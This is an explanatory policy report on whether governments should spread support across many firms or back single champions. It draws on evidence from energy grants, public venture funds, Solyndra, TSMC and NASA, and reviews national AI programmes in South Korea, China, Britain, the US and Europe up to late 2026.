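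| Winners of a first grant | Share that raised venture capital within two years |
|---|---|
| Did not apply for a second grant | 19% |
| Applied and lost | 9% |
| Applied and won | 8% |

About 37% of first-grant winners never applied for a second. Applying could occupy one or two employees for two months, and firms that had already found private investors often decided it wasn't worth the effort. So the government had to choose second-grant winners from companies that were, on average, less attractive to investors.

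Howell's *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019), a report for the department, used census records to follow the firms' growth. First grants raised employment by about 19% and revenue by about 15%, while second grants had no statistically significant effect on either. Second grants roughly doubled a firm's patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, but had a much smaller effect per dollar than first grants. Each award a firm had already won reduced the effect of another first grant on its patents by 20%. Seven companies had each applied more than 50 times.

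In 2012 the department spent $111.9 million on 111 second grants and $38.3 million on 257 first grants. Howell calculated that moving all the second-grant money to first grants would have paid for another 750 of them and multiplied the programme's effect on venture funding by at least 2.5. This assumes the extra recipients would benefit as much as the existing ones. If that year's competitions had the usual ratio of applicants to winners, the department would have funded more than 60% of applicants, well beyond the range that a comparison at the cut-off can test.

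First grants helped young firms and new technologies most. They raised the chance of venture funding by 18 percentage points in fields such as solar, wind and geothermal energy, compared with 7 points in established fields such as oil, gas and coal. Howell attributes this to the grants paying for prototypes, which gave investors something to judge. This works when a $150,000 grant is enough to pay for a meaningful test.

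### Governments as venture investors

Studies of government venture capital bear more directly on financial returns than studies of grants do. *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015) compared companies funded by private investors, by government-backed investors and by both. Government-backed investors include state-owned funds and private funds that the state supports with money or tax breaks.

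Brander, Du and Hellmann (2010), a working paper with the same title, describes the sample of 21,852 companies in 25 countries that first raised venture capital between 2000 and 2008. It counted a company as successful if it had gone public or been bought by the end of 2009. About 18.9% of the 1,918 companies with some government-backed money succeeded, compared with 15.3% of the 19,934 with only private money.

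The government's share of the funding made a large difference. Companies that got less than half of their venture money from government-backed investors did better than those with private money alone, after allowing for country, industry and year. Companies that got more than half, but not all, did worse. The poor results came mainly from years when private capital was plentiful. In those years, companies that needed government-backed investors for most of their money may have been the ones private investors had turned down.

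Small government stakes were linked to better results only when they came through privately owned funds with state support. Government-owned funds took small stakes less often, and when they took them, the results were no better than those of private investors. However, companies funded entirely by government-backed investors did about as well as those funded entirely by private ones, which doesn't fit this pattern.

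Of the companies with government-backed money, 81% had some of it in their first funding round, which makes it less likely that government investors simply joined companies that were already doing well. The researchers found the same pattern when they used differences in how much government money was available in each country and year, which an individual company could not control. They admit that this method is weaker than a true experiment, because governments may choose to be active in particular markets.

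The working paper and the published article differ on why mixed funding helps. In the 2010 paper, the advantage of having both government and private investors remained after adjustment for the amount each company raised. The 2015 article attributes the advantage largely to the additional money these companies received. It also found that markets with more government venture capital had more venture-funded companies and more money per company, so public money mostly added to private money. *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital* (Brander, Egan and Hellmann, 2008), however, had found signs that government-backed funds in Canada displaced private ones and gave companies less useful help.

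A sale or an IPO is also a rough measure of return. The data included a price for only 23% of the exits, so a company that barely repaid its investors could count the same as one that repaid them a hundredfold. Since a few winners produce most venture returns, a government could raise its success rate by four percentage points and still earn less.

More recent evidence is less favourable. Andonov, Li and Smeets (2025), in *Do Development Financial Institutions Create Impact through Venture Capital Investments?*, studied 344 public institutions set up to support economic development, such as the European Investment Fund. Between 1995 and 2021 they took part in 33,106 venture deals, mostly by putting money into private funds. The companies they backed grew about as fast as similar companies with ordinary investors, so the institutions were not choosing especially bad ones. But the institutions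 were less likely than other investors to back young companies or new fund managers, and their companies attracted fewer later investments from private sources.

This weakens the case for a government simply joining private funds as a minority investor. Institutions that took larger stakes in funds had worse exits and fewer follow-on investments, in line with the earlier finding about large government shares. Institutions that invested directly in companies were better at reaching early-stage and high-technology firms, and those deals attracted more private money. But only a few had the staff to invest directly, so their results may be due more to their unusual capability than to direct investment itself.

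### Does support work better when rivals share it?

Venture studies compare one company with another, so they can't easily show whether funding several rivals changes how all of them behave. Aghion, Cai and colleagues (2015) studied this question in *Industrial Policy and Competition*, using records of medium and large Chinese manufacturers from 1998 to 2007.

They measured how concentrated support was within each industry in each city. For subsidies, they squared each company's share of the total and added up the squares. The result is 1 if one company receives everything, and 0.1 (10 × 0.1²) if ten receive equal amounts. Subtracting the result from 1 gives a measure of spread that runs from 0, for a single recipient, towards 1 as more companies share equally. The outcome they studied was total factor productivity, which is how much a company produces from a given amount of labour, equipment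 and materials.

Going from giving one company all the subsidies to spreading them perfectly evenly was associated with productivity about 3.9 percentage points higher. Few real policies change the spread that much. The typical difference between places and years (one standard deviation) was about a third of the scale, or about 1.3 points of productivity. Across the full scale, the estimates were larger for tax breaks (8.6 to 10.3 points) and cheap loans (5.7 to 8.5 points). Giving more weight to support for young companies roughly tripled the estimate for subsidies, but giving more weight to large companies did not raise it.

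Their explanation is that companies prefer to stay out of one another's markets. Helping only one company doesn't change that, but help open to several draws them into the same market, where each has to cut its costs to stay ahead.

The paper also concludes that support works better in industries that are already competitive, but the evidence for this is weaker than for its finding about spreading support within an industry. For subsidies, the estimated effect was positive but too small to distinguish from zero. For tax breaks, the number in the table is negative but is described in the text as a gain.

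Even that finding does not prove that spreading the money caused the gains. The researchers left out each company's own subsidy when measuring the spread around it, so a productive company that attracted large subsidies could not distort its own result. They also compared each company with itself over time. But which cities spread their subsidies was not random. A city government that resists favouring one firm may also run better courts and ports, and an industry with many promising newcomers will tend to have more recipients and faster growth.

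However, the spread of subsidies was also associated with slightly less movement of market share towards the most productive companies, as one would expect if subsidies help weaker firms survive. That movement accounted for only about 5% of productivity growth in the data, so the loss of productivity growth was small.

Aghion and colleagues point out that China's market is large enough for several producers to reach an efficient size in most industries. A small country might have room for only one, but they suggest it can still create competition by making the companies it supports compete abroad, as South Korea did.

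Later evidence from China complicates the case for subsidizing many companies. Lee Branstetter and co-authors studied companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2007 to 2018. According to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Some doubts about Chinese industrial policy* (2023), less productive companies received more subsidies, and the subsidies appeared to slow their later productivity growth. So even when spreading subsidies among rivals works better than giving them all to one company, they may still do little good.

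Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, studied Chinese cities that became choosier about which companies they backed. A change in budget law that took effect in 2015 made it harder for cities to hand out subsidies, and the cities that had relied on subsidies most moved furthest towards buying shares through venture funds. Fewer new companies then started in those cities, but the new ones had more capital, and patents, citations and private venture investment all increased.

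This favours selecting companies over spreading support thinly, although the funds often invested alongside private investors and did not concentrate on a single champion. The study has two weaknesses as a test of picking skill. Cities cut subsidies while they expanded venture funds, so the gains could have come from ending bad subsidies. The researchers also judged the quality of new companies by their registered capital, which is closer to a measure of size.

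### Solyndra, Tesla and the limits of lending

In 2009 and 2010 the US Department of Energy's loan office backed two young companies with similar amounts. Solyndra, which made cylindrical solar panels, drew about $528 million of a $535 million loan that the department had guaranteed. Tesla, then a small maker of electric sports cars, borrowed $465 million under a separate programme for car manufacturers.

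Solyndra built solar panels without silicon, which was expensive when the company made its plans. The price of silicon then collapsed, ordinary panels became much cheaper, and Solyndra filed for bankruptcy in September 2011. The government lost nearly all the money it had lent the company. Tesla repaid its loan in May 2013, nine years early.

The government lent Tesla and Solyndra a total of $993 million and got back a little under half. Tesla became one of the most successful companies of the century, but the government received only its original loan back and a modest amount of interest. At 3% a year, a loan the size of Tesla's would have to run for almost 38 years to earn enough interest to cover the loss on Solyndra.

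The department had negotiated a share in Tesla's success through warrants to buy about 3.1 million Tesla shares at roughly $7.50 each. The loan agreement cancelled the warrants if Tesla repaid early, which protected the government against slow repayment but gave up any later gain. When Tesla did so, its shares traded at around $90, so the warrants would have been worth about $255 million. By the end of 2018, when the government could first have exercised them, they would have been worth about $1 billion, almost twice the Solyndra loss.

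Unlike the government, which lent Tesla money, the German carmaker Daimler bought shares. It paid about $50 million for nearly 10% of Tesla in 2009, sold part of the stake within months, and sold its remaining stake of about 4% for about $780 million in 2014. If Tesla had failed, Daimler would have lost its whole stake, and the government would have lost most of its loan.

The loan office as a whole did not do badly. By late 2014 it had lost about $780 million, or roughly 2% of the money it had committed, and had collected about $810 million in interest. These figures exclude the government's own borrowing costs. Most of the loans went to projects such as solar and wind farms, which had customers under contract and rarely failed. Spreading money over many loans works when failures are rare, but not when most companies fail and a few grow enormously, as they do in the venture data.

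### TSMC and the case for one large bet

Taiwan's government owned shares in the most successful company it backed, so it shared in the gains. In 1987 it helped found Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design, and supplied about 48% of the capital. The Dutch electronics company Philips contributed technology and paid about $58 million for 27.5%. Taiwanese businesses, some of them under heavy official pressure, supplied the rest. At the price Philips paid, the government's share cost roughly $100 million.

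The state later sold some of its shares, but its development fund still held about 6.4% of the company. TSMC was worth more than $1 trillion by 2025. At $1 trillion, that stake was worth about $64 billion, or 640 times the original investment. This is an annualised return of about 18.5% over 38 years, excluding dividends and proceeds from the shares the state sold.

A gain of that size would have covered the total loss of more than 600 other investments of the same size, so a broad programme that included TSMC would, in principle, also have made money. But Taiwan could not have afforded 600 chip plants, or probably even five, and a plant too small to compete is worth very little.

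Several things reduced the risk of Taiwan's large investment in TSMC. Taiwan had already spent more than a decade building chip research at a public institute, which had licensed technology from the American company RCA in 1976 and launched another chipmaker, UMC, in 1980. TSMC was therefore the state's second large attempt, and UMC remained as a domestic rival. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, and Philips had invested its own money in the company. TSMC also had to win customers abroad from the start, so it faced the foreign competition that Aghion and colleagues recommend for small economies.

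The same institute's work also led to Vanguard, a memory-chip maker founded in 1994. Vanguard lost money and had left the memory business by the early 2000s. Similar people had used similar methods, but they had chosen a market where Taiwan had no special advantage.

TSMC is well known because it succeeded, so other countries' national champions are a better guide to the odds. France launched its Plan Calcul in 1966 to create a national computer maker that could compete with IBM. Within ten years the company had merged with a partly American-owned rival, and French governments covered its successor's losses for years. No complete list of such attempts exists, so the failure rate is unknown.

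### What NASA's second crew contractor cost

NASA, the American space agency, paid companies to develop spacecraft for carrying astronauts because it wanted a service by a certain date, not a financial return. The Air Force had the same kind of goal in the theory of parallel projects. NASA narrowed the contest over four rounds.

| Year | Companies funded | Total awards |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5 | $50 million |
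| 2011 | 4 | $269 million |
| 2012 | 3 | $1.1 billion |
| 2014 | 2 | $6.8 billion |

The first three rounds used about 17% of the money. SpaceX, which flew first, was not one of the five companies NASA chose in 2010. It joined in the second round. If NASA had limited later rounds to the original winners, it would have excluded the company that succeeded.

In 2014 NASA awarded Boeing a contract worth up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX one worth up to $2.6 billion for the same job. Boeing had decades of experience and the higher technical rating, so NASA could easily have chosen it if there had been money for only one contractor. In 2012 some members of Congress had pressed NASA to choose a single company early to save money.

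SpaceX carried its first astronauts in May 2020. Boeing's Starliner first carried astronauts in June 2024, but thruster faults and helium leaks led NASA to bring the capsule home empty. Its two astronauts returned on a SpaceX craft the following March. In November 2025 NASA cut its commitment from six Starliner missions to four and decided that the next would carry only cargo.

If NASA had chosen only Boeing, it would have saved the $2.6 billion for SpaceX, which covered development and six missions with four seats each. But it would have had to keep buying seats on Russia's Soyuz, whose price had reached about $86 million each. Twenty-four Soyuz seats would have cost about $2.1 billion, so the second contractor cost about $500 million more than the seats it replaced. In return, NASA avoided at least four more years of depending entirely on Russia, including the period after the invasion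 of Ukraine.

If NASA had chosen only SpaceX, it would have saved most of Boeing's $4.2 billion and lost little so far except a backup. But in 2014 NASA had reason to think that Boeing was the right choice, and choosing only Boeing looks worse in hindsight than backing both.

The contracts limited NASA's costs. They set fixed prices, paid as each company reached agreed milestones, so Boeing had to absorb more than $2 billion in losses on Starliner. But a government that insists on two suppliers gives the weaker one bargaining power. NASA's inspector general found in 2019 that the agency had agreed to pay Boeing $287 million above the fixed prices, partly to keep the company in the programme.

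### Who decides when to stop?

NASA and the energy grants both started with small awards. The strongest companies stayed in NASA's contest for the later rounds because NASA remained the main customer for a crew capsule, while the best winners of the energy grants left because they could find private money. A programme that offers follow-on funding in a field with plenty of private investors should therefore pay quickly and ask for little paperwork, or spend the money on more first awards. Large later awards make more sense where the state is the only likely buyer.

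How officials set the task also affects who applies. *Opening Up Military Innovation*, by Howell, Rathje and colleagues, compared two kinds of US Air Force competition that ran at the same time. Officials specified the technology they wanted in one kind, and companies proposed their own ideas in the other, open kind. Winning an open award led to more military contracts later. Officials who cannot rank companies well may also be poor at specifying what those companies should build.

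When a government requires private investors to put in money alongside it, each company is also judged by someone who will lose money if the choice is wrong. *Public Entrepreneurial Finance around the Globe* (Bai, Bernstein and colleagues, 2022) found in a survey of 755 public programmes that such rules are common. They are more likely where governments are effective and private venture markets are well developed. Some of the success of shared funding may therefore be due to these conditions, and in a country with few venture investors the rule could leave no companies eligible.

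Co-investment protects the state only if both sides face the same losses. Private investors had put hundreds of millions of dollars into Solyndra, but this did not protect the government. When the company ran short of cash, the Department of Energy restructured its loan. In early 2011 private investors added $75 million on condition that they would be repaid before the government if the company failed, and it failed within seven months.

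Politics made it harder to stop. In an October 2010 email, an adviser to Solyndra's main investor wrote that Energy Department officials had pushed hard for the company to delay announcing layoffs until 3 November, the day after the midterm elections. The department's inspector general later found that Solyndra had given officials misleading information. Staff also described strong pressure to process loan applications, which they attributed to close attention from the administration, Congress and the applicants.

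Small grants attract less of this attention. Howell found that the energy grants went disproportionately to places whose members of Congress had seniority on the relevant committees, but the effect was very small. This did not surprise her, because the awards were small, scattered and bureaucratic. Aghion and colleagues argue that when many rivals will share the support, each expects less profit from it and so has less reason to spend money lobbying for it.

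A single champion has the most to gain from lobbying and is the most embarrassing for a government to close. A government that chooses one can reduce the problem by setting the conditions for further payments before it knows whether the company will meet them, and by letting people who did not choose the company decide whether to keep paying it. The energy department separated ranking from funding, which shows that an agency can divide such decisions, but it did so at the start of a project, when stopping costs little.

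Handing the decision from national politicians to local ones is not enough. Andonov and colleagues found that public institutions owned by cities, provinces and states had worse financial results than other public investors and attracted less follow-on money. They suggest that these institutions face less scrutiny and have too few local companies to choose from. A national fund limited to domestic AI companies has more to choose from, but perhaps not many more in a small country.

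## What have national AI programmes backed so far?

South Korea started with five teams in a contest to build a national AI model and plans to finish with two. Britain's public venture fund buys small stakes in start-ups, while the American government owns a large stake in one chipmaker. The table shows where these and other programmes stood in early December 2026.

| Programme | Public money | Companies | How the state chooses | What the state owns | Result so far |
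|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, model contest | Computing worth about 120 billion won ($90 million) in the current six-month round | 5 at the start, 3 now, 2 from February 2027 | Scores in elimination rounds | No shares | Four well-regarded models, the highest-scoring from a team since dropped |
| South Korea, frontier project | 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) planned | None yet | Open competition | Shares, on terms not yet fixed | Starts in March 2027 |
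| China, national AI fund | About 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) | Includes DeepSeek | Fund managers | About 0.28% of DeepSeek in July 2026 | Too early |
| UK, Sovereign AI Fund | £500 million, plus £140 million announced in autumn 2026 | At least 4 | Fund's own investors, alongside private funds | Shares | Too early |
| US, Intel stake | $8.9 billion | 1 | Negotiation with the company | About 10% of Intel | Paper gain |
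| Canada, support for Cohere | Up to C$240 million | 1 | Government decision | No shares | Company still growing in 2025 |
| EU, Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | €50 billion planned | – | – | – | Planned |

### South Korea's contest for a national model

In June 2025, South Korea's science ministry launched a contest to develop a Korean foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that companies can adapt to many uses. The goal was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. Entries are compared with models from the previous six months, according to 이 (2026), in a Korean technology site's report, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*. The target therefore rises whenever a foreign developer releases a better model.

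The ministry gave the five teams data and the use of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models. It planned to hold three evaluations and then support the two remaining teams until the end of 2027. A chip shortage seems to have been one reason for this design. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, recalled that the government had too few GPUs to offer when it planned the contest, according to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전*.

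In January 2026 the ministry made its first cut, dropping the teams led by NC AI and Naver Cloud, which is part of the country's biggest internet company. It then changed its rules to let in a new team, and the start-up Motif Technologies won the place. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) describes complaints that the change was unfair. But NASA had also admitted SpaceX to its crew programme after the first round, and Motif soon seemed a similarly promising late entrant.

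By August, Motif had the best score of the four remaining teams on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent measure that combines many tests. Its model scored 47, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research. The ministry dropped Motif despite saying that the team's model ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China, as Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*.

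Benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, while experts awarded 35 and users 25. Within the benchmark score, the index was worth 25 points and a public agency's test 15, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*. Motif complained that its 16-point lead over LG on the index shrank to about four points in the contest, as it would if every index score were divided by four. Motif also did worse than its rivals on how usable its model was in practice. The best and worst teams were 2.4 points apart with the experts and 5 points apart with the users, so a team could lose up to 7.4 points with those two groups, well above the four or so that Motif gained over LG on the index.

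The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said the gaps were so small that no single category had decided the result. Such small gaps make the cut hard to defend as a judgement of quality. Howell found that officials' rankings of American energy firms did not predict how the firms would perform, and separating four internationally recognised developers by a few points is a harder task. The ministry had also raised the weight of usability in the experts' marks from 10 points to 15 after the first round, though it had agreed the criteria with the companies and published them.

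The ministry has good reason to reward usability if it wants Korean offices and factories to use the model. It praised SK Telecom for large commercial deployments and Upstage for putting its model into the web portal Daum. But an established company with many customers will usually find it easier to get its model widely used than a small start-up will, so the criteria may partly have measured company size.

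Motif asked the ministry to publish the detailed scores, explain the experts' marks and say whether users had known whose model they were testing, but it did not ask to be reinstated. The ministry had published only averages and the gaps between the top and bottom teams, because it feared that publishing individual scores would harm the companies. In October the remaining teams were still LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage.

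Developers were also suspected of tuning their models to the benchmark. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis about this and left the issue out of the scores because Artificial Analysis found no sign of systematic memorisation. A panel of 185 members of the public awarded 10 of the user points, but Ryu said their votes did not change who advanced.

Epoch AI, an American research group, included all four second-round models in its list of notable AI models, and Ryu said the gap with the world's best had narrowed since the first round. It is unclear how much of this progress the public money caused. LG and SK Telecom had the means to build models without it, and Motif had received at most seven months of support before its high score. Bae conceded that many Korean workplaces still used Chinese open-weight models.

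The support is cheap by the standards of frontier AI. Each remaining team gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs for the second half of 2026, up from around 768 in the first half. An official put the cost of renting them at about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team.

### Why Korea is adding a larger bet

Nine days after dropping Motif, Bae publicly questioned whether a contest designed a year and a half earlier still suited a technology that changes every three to six months. The ministry had asked companies and experts whether Korea could catch up with the leading models by handing out more GPUs but still dividing them among rivals. Ryu said they broadly agreed that Korea had to concentrate its resources, according to the briefing transcript in 안 (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*. This is the argument that small investments achieve nothing when a project has a high minimum cost. But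 some of the companies may have favoured concentration because they expected to be chosen.

The ministry now plans to put 4.7 trillion won into a separate frontier project, with private investors adding a similar amount. It intends to spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion won on training data (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Each team in the contest now has about a tenth as many chips. The state will also buy shares this time, so it could gain financially if the project succeeds.

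Most of the terms are still undecided. The ministry has not decided whether to set up a special company for the project or whether to accept foreign investors, and the state-owned Korea Development Bank must first review the investment. The two winners of the contest will not get the money automatically, and companies that never took part can also apply, Jie (2026) reports in *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI*.

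This is awkward for the contest's three remaining teams. The ministry planned to invite applications for the frontier project in December, but it won't choose the contest's two finalists until mid-February 2027. One of the contest's expert judges said that companies were bound to find this confusing. Ryu is considering giving the finalists some advantage in the frontier project, because they entered the contest relying on the government's promises, but he doesn't want it to distort the choice. Too large an advantage would make the frontier money depend on scores from an evaluation that the minister has criticised, but companies will have less reason to trust the next contest if the finalists get too little.

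It is also unclear why Korea would need both programmes. Bae says industry needs cheaper, specialised models as well as a very powerful one. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects Korean companies and public bodies to prefer the frontier model once it exists (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out that the original contest was also supposed to produce a frontier model. He wants the government to state what the new project should achieve, since next year's frontier will be different.

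South Korea's parliament passed a budget on 2 December that includes 9.4 trillion won for AI, about 85% more than in 2026 (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*). About half, 4.6 trillion won, is for the chips, data and people needed to start work on a top-level Korean model. The head of one AI company warned that funding could be concentrated in a few places, leaving capable smaller firms without support. Ko Byoung-chul, a professor at Keimyung University, wants the government to reserve some GPUs for small firms and universities, and to buy Korean AI services so that start-ups can show other customers a record of sales.

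Korea is also spreading money more widely through its Public Growth Fund, which combines state and private money and plans to put 150 trillion won into AI, batteries, biotechnology and other fields over five years. By the end of November 2026 it had provided more than 8 trillion won ($6 billion) to AI-related firms, according to The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026). That is more than the government plans to put into the frontier project, although the fund's total includes other financial support as well as direct investment.

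### China's stake in DeepSeek

The Korean government does not expect to match the richest American companies. Ryu called that unrealistic and chose China's best open models as the target instead. DeepSeek, a leading developer of such models, became famous in January 2025 and took no outside money until 2026.

China's national AI fund, which dates from January 2025 and has about 60 billion yuan, invested in DeepSeek after reports of talks. A change in the company register in July 2026 showed the fund holding about 0.28% of DeepSeek, according to *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网.

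The national fund holds only 0.28% of DeepSeek, the country's best-known AI developer. Even if DeepSeek were worth $100 billion, the stake would be worth only about $280 million (2 billion yuan), or roughly 3% of the fund. Dina (2026) reports in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* that the company's first round raised more than $7 billion and that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied a controlling share of the money. The main outside backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

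State-linked investors played a larger part in the next round. DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion in October, some of it from China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that company records list two state-owned phone operators, China Mobile and China Telecom, among the investors. The state's total interest in DeepSeek is therefore larger than the national fund's stake, but it is spread over several bodies that may have different aims.

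DeepSeek is a poor example of a government picking a winner, because Chinese officials could see its success before they bought shares and presumably paid a price that reflected it. It does show how well funded Korea's competitors can be. DeepSeek raised about $23 billion in two rounds, more than three times what the Korean frontier project would have if private investors matched the state's money in full. DeepSeek may not spend all of that on training models, but even a Korean project built around a single company could be too small.

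### Britain's fund and its unusually large deal

The UK Sovereign AI Fund has £500 million and invests in companies from their earliest funding to their growth stage. It invests on the same terms as private investors and can also offer fast-track visas and up to a million hours of GPU time. That is enough to run about 114 GPUs for a year, but less than a quarter of the GPU time each Korean team gets in six months. The fund's five priority fields are computing hardware, new kinds of AI model, health, scientific discovery, and safety and assurance. For models, it is looking for approaches that don't need the budgets of the largest technology companies.

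The visible text on the fund's website lists investments of £1 million to £10 million, but the site's description for search engines lists £1 million to £20 million. The fund also offers grants and contracts of up to £10 million, which may explain the higher figure. The normal limit for share purchases appears to be £10 million.

The UK government's Sovereign AI fund announced at least four investments between August and November 2026. The first was in a chip start-up (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*, 2026). In November the fund provided money and computing time to back Potential Sciences, which uses AI to design medicines (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup*, 2026). It then invested in the chip designer Fractile and in Agon, which builds simulated battlefields for testing military AI.

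Private investors put money into Fractile and Agon at the same time. Agon's round raised $70 million and valued the company at $450 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026). At that valuation, £10 million would buy about 3%. Brander and colleagues linked small, shared stakes like this to better results, though not when a government-owned fund held them.

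Fractile is harder to fit into this pattern. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) reports that its funding round raised more than £500 million and valued it at over £5 billion, but does not give the state's share. Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile* repeats a Telegraph report that the fund was investing hundreds of millions of pounds, which would be at least 20 times the normal limit. The newspaper may have confused the state's share with the whole round, or counted money from the British Business Bank, another public investor in Fractile.

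The government announced another £140 million for the fund in its autumn Budget, bringing the total to £640 million. If all of it went into stakes of £10 million, the fund could back 64 companies. At Correlation Ventures' rate of one 10x return in 25 investments, there would be about a 7% chance that none of the 64 returned 10x. If £200 million went to Fractile, the rest would pay for 44 stakes, and the chance that none of those returned 10x would rise to about 17%.

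Fractile is also unlikely to return a very large multiple. Even without dilution, the company would have to be worth more than £50 billion for the new investors to make ten times their money. A smaller gain could still be worthwhile, and the government has other reasons for wanting a British chip designer. But if the state did invest £200 million, nearly a third of the fund depends on one late-stage company that other investors were also eager to back.

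### The American stake in Intel

The United States has made its best-known investment in a chipmaker, not in a developer of AI models. In August 2025 the government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for 433.3 million new shares in Intel, about 10% of the company. The money came from grants it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid. The government could therefore profit from support that would otherwise have brought it no financial gain, at little extra cost to the taxpayer.

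The US government paid $20.47 a share for its stake in Intel when the market price was $24.80, which gave it a paper gain of almost $1.9 billion on the first day. By the end of 2025 the shares traded at around $37, and the stake was worth about $16 billion. This gain is little evidence of the government's skill at choosing companies. It picked Intel because Intel was the largest American-owned maker of advanced processors and was in trouble, and part of the gain came from the discount. The government also agreed not to take a board seat.

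The administration also reportedly discussed taking shares in OpenAI and other AI developers. Those talks committed no money, and the planned title of "national champion" would not give the Treasury any shares. Buying into a frontier developer would also differ from the Intel deal, because the government had no unpaid grants as large as Intel's to convert into shares, and investors were competing to buy shares in these companies.

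### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Cohere

Governments have placed their hopes in three smaller domestic developers for several years. Of the three, France's Mistral AI has done best for its early investors. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, joined private investors in the company's first funding round in June 2023, which raised €105 million at a reported valuation of €240 million. In September 2025 a round led by ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. That is about 49 times the first valuation, although three later rounds diluted the early investors' stakes and their gain is unrealised.

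The French state has also become a customer of Mistral, whose framework agreement with the armed forces ministry was announced by the ministry in January 2026. But Mistral was one of many start-ups Bpifrance invested in, and France did not stake its technology budget on the company at the start. Mistral's success therefore supports buying many small stakes early at least as strongly as it supports choosing a champion.

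The German developer Aleph Alpha received a great deal of official encouragement. When it announced more than $500 million in funding in November 2023, the economy minister, Robert Habeck, stressed the importance of Germany having its own AI. Only about €110 million of this was for shares. Much of the rest was research money and orders from its backers, which included the owner of the supermarket chain Lidl. By September 2024 Aleph Alpha had stopped trying to compete with the largest general-purpose models and was focusing on software that helps companies and public offices use AI. This fits Santoleri's finding that official approval without public money does little for a company.

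Canada gave Cohere, which builds AI models for businesses, more direct help. In December 2024 the government promised up to C$240 million towards computing capacity in a new Canadian data centre. Cohere was worth about $7 billion in September 2025, up from $5.5 billion in July 2024. If the government had spent the same money on shares at the July 2024 valuation, it would have owned about 3% of the company. It chose to fund computing capacity instead, so the financial gain will go to Cohere's shareholders.

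It is hard to judge a concentrated strategy from any of these companies, because private investors supplied most of the money in each case and the governments contributed little compared with what the leading American developers were raising.

### Announced money and money spent

The programmes with the largest announced figures tend to have done the least so far. The EU's Sovereign Tech Equity Fund has a planned size of €50 billion, but this is only what the EU hopes to invest. Announced totals can also consist largely of private pledges. When the European Commission launched its earlier InvestAI initiative in February 2025, it spoke of €200 billion, of which €150 billion was a pledge from private companies and investors.

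Korea's 150 trillion won Public Growth Fund covers seven kinds of project over five years, and AI-related firms had received a little over 5% of that amount by November 2026. Parliament has approved the money for the frontier model, but no company has received any of it. In Britain, Fractile raised £500 million, which happens to equal the British fund's original size, but much of the money came from private investors such as CapitalG and Lightspeed.

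The programmes in the table are all too recent for anyone to judge their financial returns. Britain made the investments described here within the last five months, and China's stake in DeepSeek is about as recent. The American stake in Intel is older and has gained value, but the government has not turned that gain into cash. Bpifrance first invested in Mistral three and a half years ago, which is still early for a venture investment.

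Korea's contest has run for a year and a half and helped to produce several capable models, but it has not reached its 95% target, which the ministry now considers too vague for the frontier project. The ministry expects to name the contest's two finalists in February 2027, and the recipient of the frontier money that month at the earliest. If it gives the money to a company that it dropped from the contest or that never entered, the contest will have done little to identify the team Korea wants to back.

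## How does AI differ from the dot-com companies as an investment?

The venture-backed internet companies that Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller studied had raised an average of $23.5 million each. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $190 million a day. At that rate, it spends the average dot-com's venture funding in roughly three hours, or six after adjusting for inflation. Costs like these are why South Korea is planning a larger, more concentrated bet, and the main reason to doubt that evidence from the 1990s applies to AI.

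### What one competitor costs

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before its IPO in November 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it was a non-cash accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The charge grew because the notes had become more valuable.

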